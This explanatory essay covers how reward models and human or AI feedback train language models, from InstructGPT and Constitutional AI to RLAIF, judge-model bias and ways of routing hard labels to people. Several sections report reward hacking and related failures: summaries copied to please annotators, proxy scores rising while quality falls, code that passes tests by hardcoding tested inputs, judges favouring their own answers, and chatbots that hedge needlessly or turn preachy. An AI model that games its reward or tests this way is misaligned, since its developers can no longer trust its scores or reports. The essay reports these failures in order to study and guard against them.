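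The reward model's scores also reflected partial corrections, although its training data contained only untouched drafts and finished corrections. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied a writer's edits to a paragraph one at a time, the median score rose by 0.2 with each edit.

They then had a language model trained on the writers' edits produce 20 revisions of each draft, and used the reward model to pick the one with the highest score. Nine professional writers ranked this revision against a randomly chosen one and the original draft, for 100 drafts. The picked revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the original 2.26, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward model in 66% of comparisons overall. An individual writer agreed only 55% of the time when two scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they were more than three points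 apart. A developer using such a reward model should therefore treat small differences in score as ties.

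## Extending human judgments with a reward model

Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model to choose among 20 finished revisions. In RLHF, a reward model scores every answer the language model gives during training, so the result of training depends on how well the reward model generalizes from a limited number of human judgments to new answers.

### InstructGPT step by step

InstructGPT is an old model, from March 2022, but Ouyang and colleagues documented its numbers well. They hired about 40 contractors as annotators through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates first took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time and whose replies scored 6 out of 7.

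The work had three steps:

1. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with SFT on the annotators' demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.
2. The annotators ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion weights on the rankings.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts from customers, and PPO adjusted it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

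The third step used 256,000 answers, about eight per prompt, in batches of 512. The weights changed after each batch, so the next batch came from a slightly different model and needed new scores. Forty people who each judged one answer a minute could have supplied all the scores in about 107 hours. That would have been feasible for one run, but OpenAI trained models of three sizes, with several variants of the method, and each run would have taken all forty people another 107 hours. A reward model can score the answers in any number of runs using only computing time.

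People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. When both models had 175 billion weights, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. SFT produced part of this gain and reinforcement learning added more. Together, the two took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

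As a side effect, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into this training. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well.

### How far a judgment goes

A ranking of *K* answers contains a preference pair for every two answers in it:

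$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The 33,000 rankings therefore contain between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and the annotator had to read each prompt only once.

The pairs overlap, though. If an annotator ranks answer A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine supplies at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could supply. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, meaning it memorized the training pairs and got worse at judging new ones. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their loss.

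The probability in the reward model's loss is known as the Bradley–Terry model, and can also be written as a ratio:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. An answer that scores 1 should beat a typical demonstration about 73% of the time.

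Differences in reward model scores add up, so the model can predict preferences between answers that no annotator has compared. Suppose a telescope answer with three correct points scores 1 more than an answer about galaxies alone, which scores 1 more than Bard's answer. The first answer then scores 2 more than Bard's, which gives a predicted 88% chance that an annotator would prefer it. This works as long as everyone's preferences fit on one scale. If half the annotators want two short points for the child and half want three detailed ones, the reward model will score both answers about the same, even though every annotator prefers one of them.

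To test whether reward models could predict the choices of people they weren't trained on, Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators in the training data and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. For comparison, two annotators agreed with each other 73% of the time. Even a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single annotator only about 84% of the time, because two people who each pick that answer with a probability of 84% will agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²).

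OpenAI tried the method on smaller models before InstructGPT. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) both trained models to write summaries. In both projects, the reward model scored more answers per human judgment than it did for InstructGPT.

| Project | Human judgments | Answers scored in one run | Answers per judgment |
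|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 60,000 choices of the best of four | 2 million | 33 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 65,000 comparisons of two | 1 million | 15 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 rankings of four to nine | 256,000 | 8 |

Reward models improve slowly with more human judgments. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

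### Where corrections come in

None of these projects trained on corrections, although all three papers suggest collecting them. Ziegler and colleagues reasoned that when all four summaries have faults, two honest annotators may choose different summaries because they disagree about which fault is worst. If each suggests a correction instead, each will probably accept that the other has found a real problem.

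Corrected answers can improve the rankings as well as replace demonstrations as SFT targets. An annotator who has ranked four answers can correct the best one and place the result on top, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 3. The corrected answer forms a new pair with each existing answer, which raises the number of pairs from 6 to 10, or from 36 to 45 if the annotator ranked nine answers. After reinforcement learning, annotators can also correct the new model's answers for the next round.

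A reward model is worth testing before it is used in training, to see whether it scores corrected text higher than the original. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators improve summaries with small edits, and had other annotators compare the two versions without knowing which was edited. People preferred the edited version about 85% of the time. The larger reward model, trained only on comparisons, scored it higher about 83% of the time.

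Changing a single word could move the reward model's score a lot. When an annotator changed "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a girl's feelings, the score rose by 0.82, which means a predicted 69% chance that people prefer the edited version. Another summary was about a writer whose phone someone had smashed, but it described the loss as that of a good friend. When the annotator corrected "friend" to "phone", the score fell by 0.64, which means a predicted chance of only 35% that people prefer the correction.

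Length was a more systematic problem. When the edit made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 63–66% of the time (the paper gives slightly different figures in two places). When the edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred it as often as people did. The model had apparently learned that longer summaries tend to be better. Changing "the very first pictures" to "its first pictures" shortens the answer, so a reward model like this one might undervalue that kind of correction.

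Any developer with a few hundred corrected answers can repeat the test, analyzing shortened and lengthened answers separately. If the reward model scores the originals higher, reinforcement learning will train the language model away from the annotators' corrections, so the developer should add the corrections to the reward model's training data before starting reinforcement learning.

### Annotators who rewarded copying

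Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. During training, Scale AI's annotators continuously supplied new judgments, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times.

The model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

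The annotators had some reason to prefer copied sentences, which are usually true to their source. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the copying model, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained with SFT on human summaries. The instructions told annotators to penalize inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. But copying is also very quick to check for, so an annotator could work fast by looking for little else. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 61% of the time, but with an annotator only 38% or 46% of the time, since the paper gives different figures in different places.

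Because judgments were collected continuously, some of a poor annotator's judgments could already be in the reward model by the time Scale AI identified that person. In another incident, a programming mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The instructions told annotators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers later suggested that any annotator should be able to halt training, as any worker at Toyota can stop the assembly line. That still seems like a good idea for a project in which annotators see new answers before the researchers do.

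Stiennon and colleagues instead collected judgments in large batches, which left time to check them, and worked much more closely with the annotators. New annotators went through paid training in which they compared summaries and immediately saw what the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers paid by the hour, answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call.

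Before reading the original post, annotators also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguous wording. A reviewer of corrections could do the same by reading the corrected answer before the original.

The annotators now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These were choices between two summaries, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. But in 2019 the annotators agreed with the researchers much less than the researchers agreed with each other, and in 2020 that gap was gone. The batches and the closer contact began at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

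Surprisingly, leaving out the annotators with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model, and neither did leaving out low-confidence judgments. A majority vote of three annotators matched the researchers' judgments more often than a single annotator did (77% against 72%), but Stiennon and colleagues usually preferred to spend the money on more comparisons. Errors probably matter more in corrections used for SFT.

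### Why labels go stale

A reward model learns from an earlier version of the language model's answers, but reinforcement learning changes how the language model answers. Suppose annotators compare hundreds of answers about telescopes, and the reward model learns to give lower scores to the many that contain false claims. The retrained language model makes fewer false claims but now ends every answer with three excited questions for the child. No annotator has compared answers like that, so the reward model's scores for them are guesses.

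Stiennon's reward model agreed with annotators on 69.7% of comparisons between summaries from the SFT model, but on only 62.3% of those between summaries from the model after reinforcement learning. The annotators' agreement with each other also fell, from about 71% to 60%, so the newer summaries were probably harder to tell apart. The decline is therefore not entirely due to the reward model being out of date.

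The usual remedy is to collect data in rounds. Annotators judge a batch of answers from the current model, the developer trains the reward model on all the judgments so far, and reinforcement learning runs with the reward model fixed. Then annotators judge answers from the new model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended this as a compromise between collecting judgments continuously and collecting them all at the start. In their experiments, people preferred Reddit summaries from the model trained with continuous collection over those from the model trained on judgments collected at the start 64% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71%). Continuous collection made no difference on a simpler task, continuing stories in a cheerful or descriptive style.

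Lambert notes that Meta went through 14 rounds for Llama 2. He says a typical small vendor contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches of comparisons for six weeks. The developer spends the first weeks mainly sorting out the instructions, and discards more of the data from those weeks than it does later. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If the developer's training software isn't ready in time, the comparisons become outdated before they are used, and annotators keep comparing answers from a model the team no longer trusts.

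How long a correction stays useful depends on how it is used. The sentence about the 2004 photograph will still be true when the next model is trained, and Lambert exempts human-written target answers from the need for on-policy data. The pair of Bard's false sentence and its correction becomes much less useful once the model stops making that mistake. It therefore helps to record the model version with every correction, so that recent pairs can train the reward model and older corrections can still serve as SFT targets.

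Annotators' standards can also shift. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as people got used to the changing model. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including comparisons between the SFT model's summaries and human ones in most batches. Since the two kinds of summary didn't change, a change in how often annotators preferred the human ones would have meant that the annotators had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

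### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Over-optimization means that the reward model's scores keep rising while human approval falls. Each score partly reflects the answer's quality and partly reflects the model's error. Searching for the highest-scoring answers finds good answers at first, but it also favors answers whose scores are too high. Once the easy improvements in quality are gone, further increases in score come mostly from error.

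Stiennon and colleagues measured this by training a series of models against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for moving away from the starting model. At first, people liked the summaries more. With further training, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries even more, but people liked them less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The team's final large model was at a distance of 14 from the starting model, measured by the D_KL term in the penalty. At a distance of 250, the summaries were long, poor and full of odd mannerisms.

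Measuring this with people is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in their place. A second reward model, the proxy, stood in for the one a developer would train. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. With made-up values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the gold score changes like this:

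| Distance from the starting model (D_KL) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 1.4 |
| 148 | 0 |
| 250 | −1.6 |

The best stopping distance is about 20. At 148, the model is no better than it was before reinforcement learning, although the proxy's scores may have risen the whole time.

In these experiments, the penalty let the language model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty seems mainly to slow optimization, so a developer still has to find out where to stop. Larger language models gained less from the training but over-optimized by about the same amount.

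*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found overoptimization even in methods that leave out the reward model, such as DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the same curve fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

More human judgments should move the turning point further out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for how performance depends on the amount of preference data and the distance. The gold model had 70 billion weights, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. A developer could use such a formula to estimate whether another round of comparisons is worth paying for, though people are less consistent than a gold model, even one with noise added.

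The developer can check directly for a decline in quality by having people compare 200 new answers with the starting model's answers at each of several points during training. Each win rate will have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline. The developer can then keep the version people liked best, even if the reward model gives a later one a higher score.

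A reward model can also amplify a preference that annotators were told to apply. OpenAI told its annotators to favor answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the annotators tended to reward hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same.

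### Did people patch GPT-3 by hand?

In early 2022 the economist Gary Smith published some of GPT-3's silly answers. He had entered the question of whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes four times. Two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. In March he entered the question again and got the same sensible warning twice. He had just read that OpenAI used about 40 contractors to label data, and in Mind Matters (2022) he concluded that they were correcting GPT-3's answers by hand. In April another writer, also in Mind Matters (2022), suspected that a person was supplying GPT-3 with answers.

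*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, spread Smith's argument and later retracted it. OpenAI told the reporter Katyanna Quach that it "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers", and Smith said he had been mistaken. The post does not settle why the answers changed, but suggests an unannounced update or the program's settings as possible causes.

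An update would explain the improvement between January and March. Some of the March answers also look like InstructGPT output. When Smith asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 replied that there was "no definitive answer". A model trained to hedge might write that, but a person paid to make the program look clever is unlikely to have done so.

Smith's other evidence was that several bad answers became good overnight, as if someone had read his questions and corrected the answers. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. When a commenter on the blog asked the campfire question four times, the model recommended the match three times and once answered that either would do. If the model gets such questions right 75% of the time, it will correctly answer 75% of the questions it got wrong the day before, even if nobody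 has changed it. The post lists five questions with evasive answers that had improved a day later. All five would improve by chance about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), and more often if Smith retried other questions and didn't report them.

Smith also found that a reworded question, about using a box or a match to start a fire, still got an evasive answer. Rewording is a good test because a handwritten answer to one question shouldn't help with another. But one failure is weak evidence when the model already fails a quarter of the time. To test this properly, Smith would need to ask each question about 20 times before the suspected change and 20 times after it.

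| What to measure | If someone wrote an answer to one question | If the model learned something general |
|---|---|---|
| The published question | Nearly the same text every time | Mostly right, usually in varying words |
| Ten rewordings of it | Little or no improvement | About as much improvement as the original |
| New questions of the same kind | No improvement | Improvement |
| Timing | Only questions that someone submitted improve | Many questions improve together, with a new version |

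SFT on a corrected answer to the published question would give a result in between, improving answers to the original question most and answers to the rewordings somewhat less. That isn't dishonest, but it makes the published question useless as a test.

The blogger Scott Alexander ran a small version of this test in *My Bet*. He gave a newer version of GPT-3 the exact questions that the critic Gary Marcus had used against an earlier model, plus a similar new question for each. He concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand.

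InstructGPT's evaluation is stronger evidence. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time on test prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred it at about the same rate. The model could also follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although about 96% of its training data was in English and very little of it was code.

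OpenAI ran these tests itself, on research models, so they can't rule out that someone edited an answer in the public product. The new annotators also came from the same vendors as the old ones. But a list of handwritten answers wouldn't have helped with prompts that nobody had seen, so it can't account for the improvement.

The same reasoning applies to any correction project. Before annotators correct a failure like Bard's telescope answer, someone can write ten related questions, about other telescopes and other "firsts", and keep them out of the training data. If the model also improves on those questions, it has learned more than the corrected sentence.

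## When automated feedback can replace people

A reward model can extend human judgments to millions of new answers, but people must first make those judgments. Developers now have three main ways to automate that step too. They can have a language model judge or revise answers according to written principles. They can write a program that checks answers by running tests, verifying a proof or comparing a result with a known one. Or they can train a model on human corrections to imitate the people who made them.

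A judge model told to prefer accurate answers could catch the false claim in Bard's telescope answer if it had learned about the 2004 photograph in pretraining. A program could check a year against the correct one, but not whether an explanation suits a nine-year-old. A model trained on corrections might learn to soften every claim about a "first", including the true ones.

### Written principles instead of labels for harm

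Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, even with dangerous requests. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 principles in plain English, and the procedure had five steps:

1. The model answered a prompt meant to provoke a harmful reply. When the prompt asked for help with hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model recommended an app.
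2. The model critiqued its own answer under a randomly chosen principle. It pointed out that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model revised the answer, which now advised against the hacking. It went through steps 2 and 3 four times for each prompt.
4. The researchers used the revisions as SFT targets for a pretrained model, along with ordinary helpful answers.
5. The new model gave two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model chose the less harmful one under a randomly chosen principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it in reinforcement learning.

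Steps 2 to 4 automate correction, and step 5 automates comparison. Some critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models revised almost as well without writing a critique first.

In step 5, the feedback model gave a probability *p* that the first answer was the better one, instead of simply naming a winner. The reward model's loss then becomes

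$$L = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals *p*. A label of 60% therefore pulls the scores towards a gap of 0.41, and a label of 99% towards a gap of 4.6. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the chatbot learned to give more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

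Crowdworkers found the finished chatbot less harmful than one trained with human labels for harm, but the test was somewhat unfair to the human labels. Crowdworkers in the test had instructions to prefer an answer that explains an objection over one that dodges the question. The older labelers had no such instructions, and the chatbot trained on their choices had learned to be evasive. New human labels collected with the same instructions might have done as well as the AI labels.

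The experiment also showed how easily a developer can change what the labels reward. With too much training, the chatbot became preachy and told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most provocative prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. With human labels, they would have had to write new instructions and collect the comparisons again.

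People still made many of the decisions. The researchers chose the principles in what they call an ad hoc way and wrote examples of how to critique and revise. People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 provocative prompts. They also supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, about 43% of the reward model's training data, because the AI labels covered only harm.

### AI labels compared with human labels

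*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI feedback more directly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preference labels. The researchers, at Google, trained a small version of the company's PaLM 2 model once with human labels from existing datasets and once with labels from a much larger PaLM 2. Human raters then judged the results.

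| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

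In direct comparisons, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Adjusting for length lowered these figures to 47% and 50%. The raters who judged harmlessness didn't have to penalize evasive replies, so the objection to Anthropic's comparison doesn't apply here.

Surprisingly, less accurate reward models produced equally good chatbots, probably in part because the accuracy test used labels from the same datasets as the human training labels. A reward model can score well on such a test by learning those annotators' quirks, which other raters may not share. This is a reason to judge AI labels by the model they produce as well as by how often they match old human labels.

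Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's 2023 price, although PaLM 2 had supplied the labels. It covered judging each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because the order could affect the judge's choice. The human figure assumed a standard, non-expert rate for reading 304 words. Neither figure included setup costs. An attorney who charges $400 an hour would cost $33 for a five-minute comparison, so AI labels could save the most in the fields where developers find it hardest to tell whether the AI judge is right.

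An AI judge can also score answers during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. In one of Lee's experiments, the judge rated each summary from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model based on a same-size judge's labels, or 56% after adjustment for length. Direct scoring avoids stale reward models, since the judge hasn't been trained on an earlier model's answers, but the developer has to run the judge on every new answer.

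### Revisions by a stronger model

For a correction project, a model's ability to improve an answer matters more than its ability to pick the better of two. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared this with three other ways of making preference pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows each method's gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a test of difficult questions with known answers. The original model scored 41.45% on this test.

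| Preferred answer in each pair | Best gain with any loss | Gain with plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the model's answer | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| The better of two answers by the model, chosen by GPT-4 Turbo | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| The better of several other models' answers, chosen by an AI judge | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, written from scratch | 2.45 | −5.00 |

Revisions did best only with an anchored loss. With plain DPO, they did worse than a simple choice between two of the model's own answers, which fits the warnings about training on similar pairs. The gains are also inflated, because each comes from the best of 18 versions saved during training, chosen by score on the same test. Averaged over all 18 versions, the gain from revisions was 2.93 points. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers to mostly simple prompts, pairs chosen from the model's own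 answers did better than revisions (7.63 points against 5.08).

GPT-4 Turbo over-edited, much as people do. When editing an answer about a table of restaurants, it correctly changed the number of restaurants in Paris from two to three, but it also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The experiment had no human corrections for comparison.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) compared people with AI on a narrow kind of correction. Participants agreed with the annotations 72.3% of the time on average, with no significant difference between AI and human annotations. They preferred the AI's writing style and formatting, though fewer than half chose the AI outright. A developer running a similar test should give both versions the same formatting, so that participants don't mistake a tidier layout for a better correction.

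### Models that imitate the correctors

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used the comments and corrections in HelpSteer3 to train a feedback model and an edit model, both starting from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The feedback model writes ten comments on an answer. A program removes any comments that call the answer perfect, and the edit model rewrites the answer using up to three of the remaining comments. They applied this system to answers by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, and also tried having that model comment on and edit its own answers.

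| System | Arena Hard (95% interval) | AlpacaEval | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 85.0 (83.5–86.5) | 57.6 | 2,200 |
| The model's own comments and edits | 84.6 (83.1–85.8) | 64.6 | 3,587 |
| Trained feedback model, the model's own edits | 85.4 (83.8–86.8) | 66.2 | 2,321 |
| Trained edit model without comments | 84.5 (83.1–85.9) | 67.4 | 2,534 |
| Both trained models, SFT only | 86.4 (84.9–87.9) | 64.4 | 2,284 |
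| Both trained models, edit model also trained with reinforcement learning | 87.0 (85.5–88.7) | 62.8 | 2,614 |

Arena Hard contains difficult prompts, such as one about memory and performance in a cloud-computing service. AlpacaEval's are easier, and a typical one asks how US states got their names. On Arena Hard, the models trained on human work did best, and self-editing slightly lowered the score. On AlpacaEval, self-editing beat the full system. The model's comments on its own answers were four to five times as long as the trained feedback model's, and often asked for more detail. These lengths are for answers on another benchmark, MT Bench.

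The intervals for 84.6, 85.0 and 87.0 overlap, so this is only modest evidence that human data helps on difficult prompts. The effect was much clearer with a weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 74.8 with the full system. Those two intervals are far apart. But Wang and colleagues didn't report how well that model edits its own answers, so some of the gain might have been possible without human corrections.

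Before reinforcement learning, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear faults. Supervised fine-tuning probably caused this. Human editors keep most of an answer's words, so a model can get a low loss on most tokens by copying. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model to score good edits above both bad edits and unchanged answers. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the edit model stopped returning answers unchanged. Developers of edit models should therefore measure how often their models do this.

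Wang and colleagues also tested a larger version of the system, which generates eight answers with 16 useful comments on each and then has another model select the best result. It scored 92.7 on Arena Hard. Three in-house annotators compared its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, 44 of which were usable. The system's answer was better on 16, worse on 7 and about the same on 21, and most of the differences were slight. If the system made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The comparison didn't include the simpler system that scored 87.0.

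To avoid running several models for every user, Wang and colleagues used the larger system's answers to about 22,000 prompts as SFT targets. This training raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8. Much of that gain probably came from copying a stronger model, because Nemotron, which had written the first drafts, already scored 85.0. The same training raised Nemotron's score to 88.4, and that smaller gain is a better estimate of what the comments, edits and selection added.

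### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can grade the answer instead of a person. It can run code against tests, or compare the solution to a math problem with the known answer, and give a reward of 1 or 0. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero's reasoning this way. The check costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time, and confident writing doesn't affect it.

A developer can also generate pairs of answers in a way that determines which one is preferred. In Lambert's example, the prompt is to write a poem about a goldfish and start every sentence with "g". The model writes one poem with the "g" rule in the prompt and another without it, and the poem that follows the rule becomes the preferred answer.

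However, the program doesn't check whether the poem is any good. A poem that repeats "Goldfish glide" twenty times also follows the rule. Code can pass every test by returning the expected results for only the tested inputs, and an astronomy answer can contain the year 2004 alongside a false explanation. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such answers, so someone should read a sample of the answers that earn full reward.

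*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which combined human and AI labeling, found that language models were more reliable than human annotators on math and programming, since few annotators are experts in every kind of problem. General annotators are therefore a poor choice for these tasks, even when no exact check exists. People are more useful for writing the tests or judging whether an explanation makes sense to a beginner.

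### Mistakes that more labels don't correct

Collecting many human labels partly cancels out individual carelessness, but a single judge model's mistakes tend to go in the same direction, so adding more of its labels doesn't remove them. Suppose 60% of parents prefer the shorter of two kinds of telescope answer, but an AI judge prefers it only 45% of the time. With 100,000 AI labels, the developer would measure the wrong figure, 45%, to within about 0.3 percentage points. With 200 human labels, the developer would measure the right figure, 60%, to within about seven points.

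Many judge models favor their own writing. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the answers' quality justified. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from the same company. Older Claude models showed almost no bias toward their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *UDA* (2025) reports that on Arena Hard prompts the bias ranged from −38% to +90%, depending on the judge.

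Some of a judge model's apparent favoritism toward its own answers can be accurate judgment, because a strong model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses this problem and cites research linking self-preference to text to which the judge assigns high probability. If that link is right, the bias is especially likely to affect human corrections, which often contain wording the model rates as improbable. A developer can test for it by giving the judge a few hundred pairs of original and corrected answers that people have already checked. If the judge often prefers the original where people preferred the correction, its labels will counteract the annotators' corrections.

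Using a judge from another company reduces favoritism but may not help with false beliefs. If many web pages say that Webb took the first picture of an exoplanet, models from several companies may have learned the same mistake. A crowdworker may also believe it, but instructions can require the person to open a source. A developer should give the AI judge a search tool so that it can check sources too. OpenAI's critic models found planted bugs that experienced programmers missed, so combining AI and human checks is most useful when they miss different errors.

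AI judges are also weak at predicting what a particular person wants. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) gave a language model some of each buyer's earlier choices between two texts and had it predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time on average and did better than chance for 79.2% of the buyers. The paper concludes that this is good enough for early diagnosis but not for replacing human evaluation.

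The choice between human and AI labels also affects whose values the model learns. A constitution of 16 principles is easier to understand than 100,000 preferences, which Bai and colleagues rightly count as an advantage. But a short principle still leaves a lot to the feedback model's interpretation, which comes from its training data. Under one of their principles, the feedback model picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give, and people disagree about what that is. Bai and colleagues thought a wider group of people should write such principles in future. It would also help if that group checked how the feedback model applies them to real answers.

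### Sending the difficult cases to people

A developer can have a model label most answers and reserve people for the rest. Simply pooling the two kinds of label may achieve little. In Lee's experiment, people preferred summaries from a model trained on both kinds to the SFT model's summaries 71% of the time. The rate was 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. One possible reason is that the model's labels can far outnumber the human ones. In the telescope example, if the developer mixes 1,000 human labels with 99,000 from the biased judge, the human labels hardly change the average preference for short answers, which is 45.15%.

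*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports better results from estimating and correcting the judge's bias than from such a mixture. In the simplest version, people and the judge label the same sample. If people choose the shorter answer 15 percentage points more often than the judge does, the developer adjusts the judge's other labels accordingly. If the judge undervalues short answers about astronomy but overvalues them about law, one overall adjustment isn't enough, so the shared sample has to cover both subjects.

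In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the individual labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o labeled every pair of answers, and a reward model trained on those labels then scored both answers in each pair. If the answer GPT-4o preferred scored much higher, the label was probably right. If the scores were close, or the other answer scored somewhat higher, the pair went to a person. If the other answer scored much higher, the program reversed the label without asking anyone.

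The next reward model learned from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that seemed reliable. After six or seven rounds, people had labeled 6% of the pairs in a conversation dataset and 7% in a summary dataset. The final reward model labeled all the pairs for DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the trained models against an SFT model.

| Labels used for DPO | Conversations: win rate | Summaries: win rate |
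|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus 6–7% human labels on the suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results make human labels look easier to replace than they are. The experiment used "human" labels from old datasets instead of collecting new ones. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all of these labels, then reversed the ones that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. The final labels therefore partly reflected a reward model's predictions, which another reward model could learn more easily than the views of real annotators. Labels from real annotators on 6% of the pairs would probably help less.

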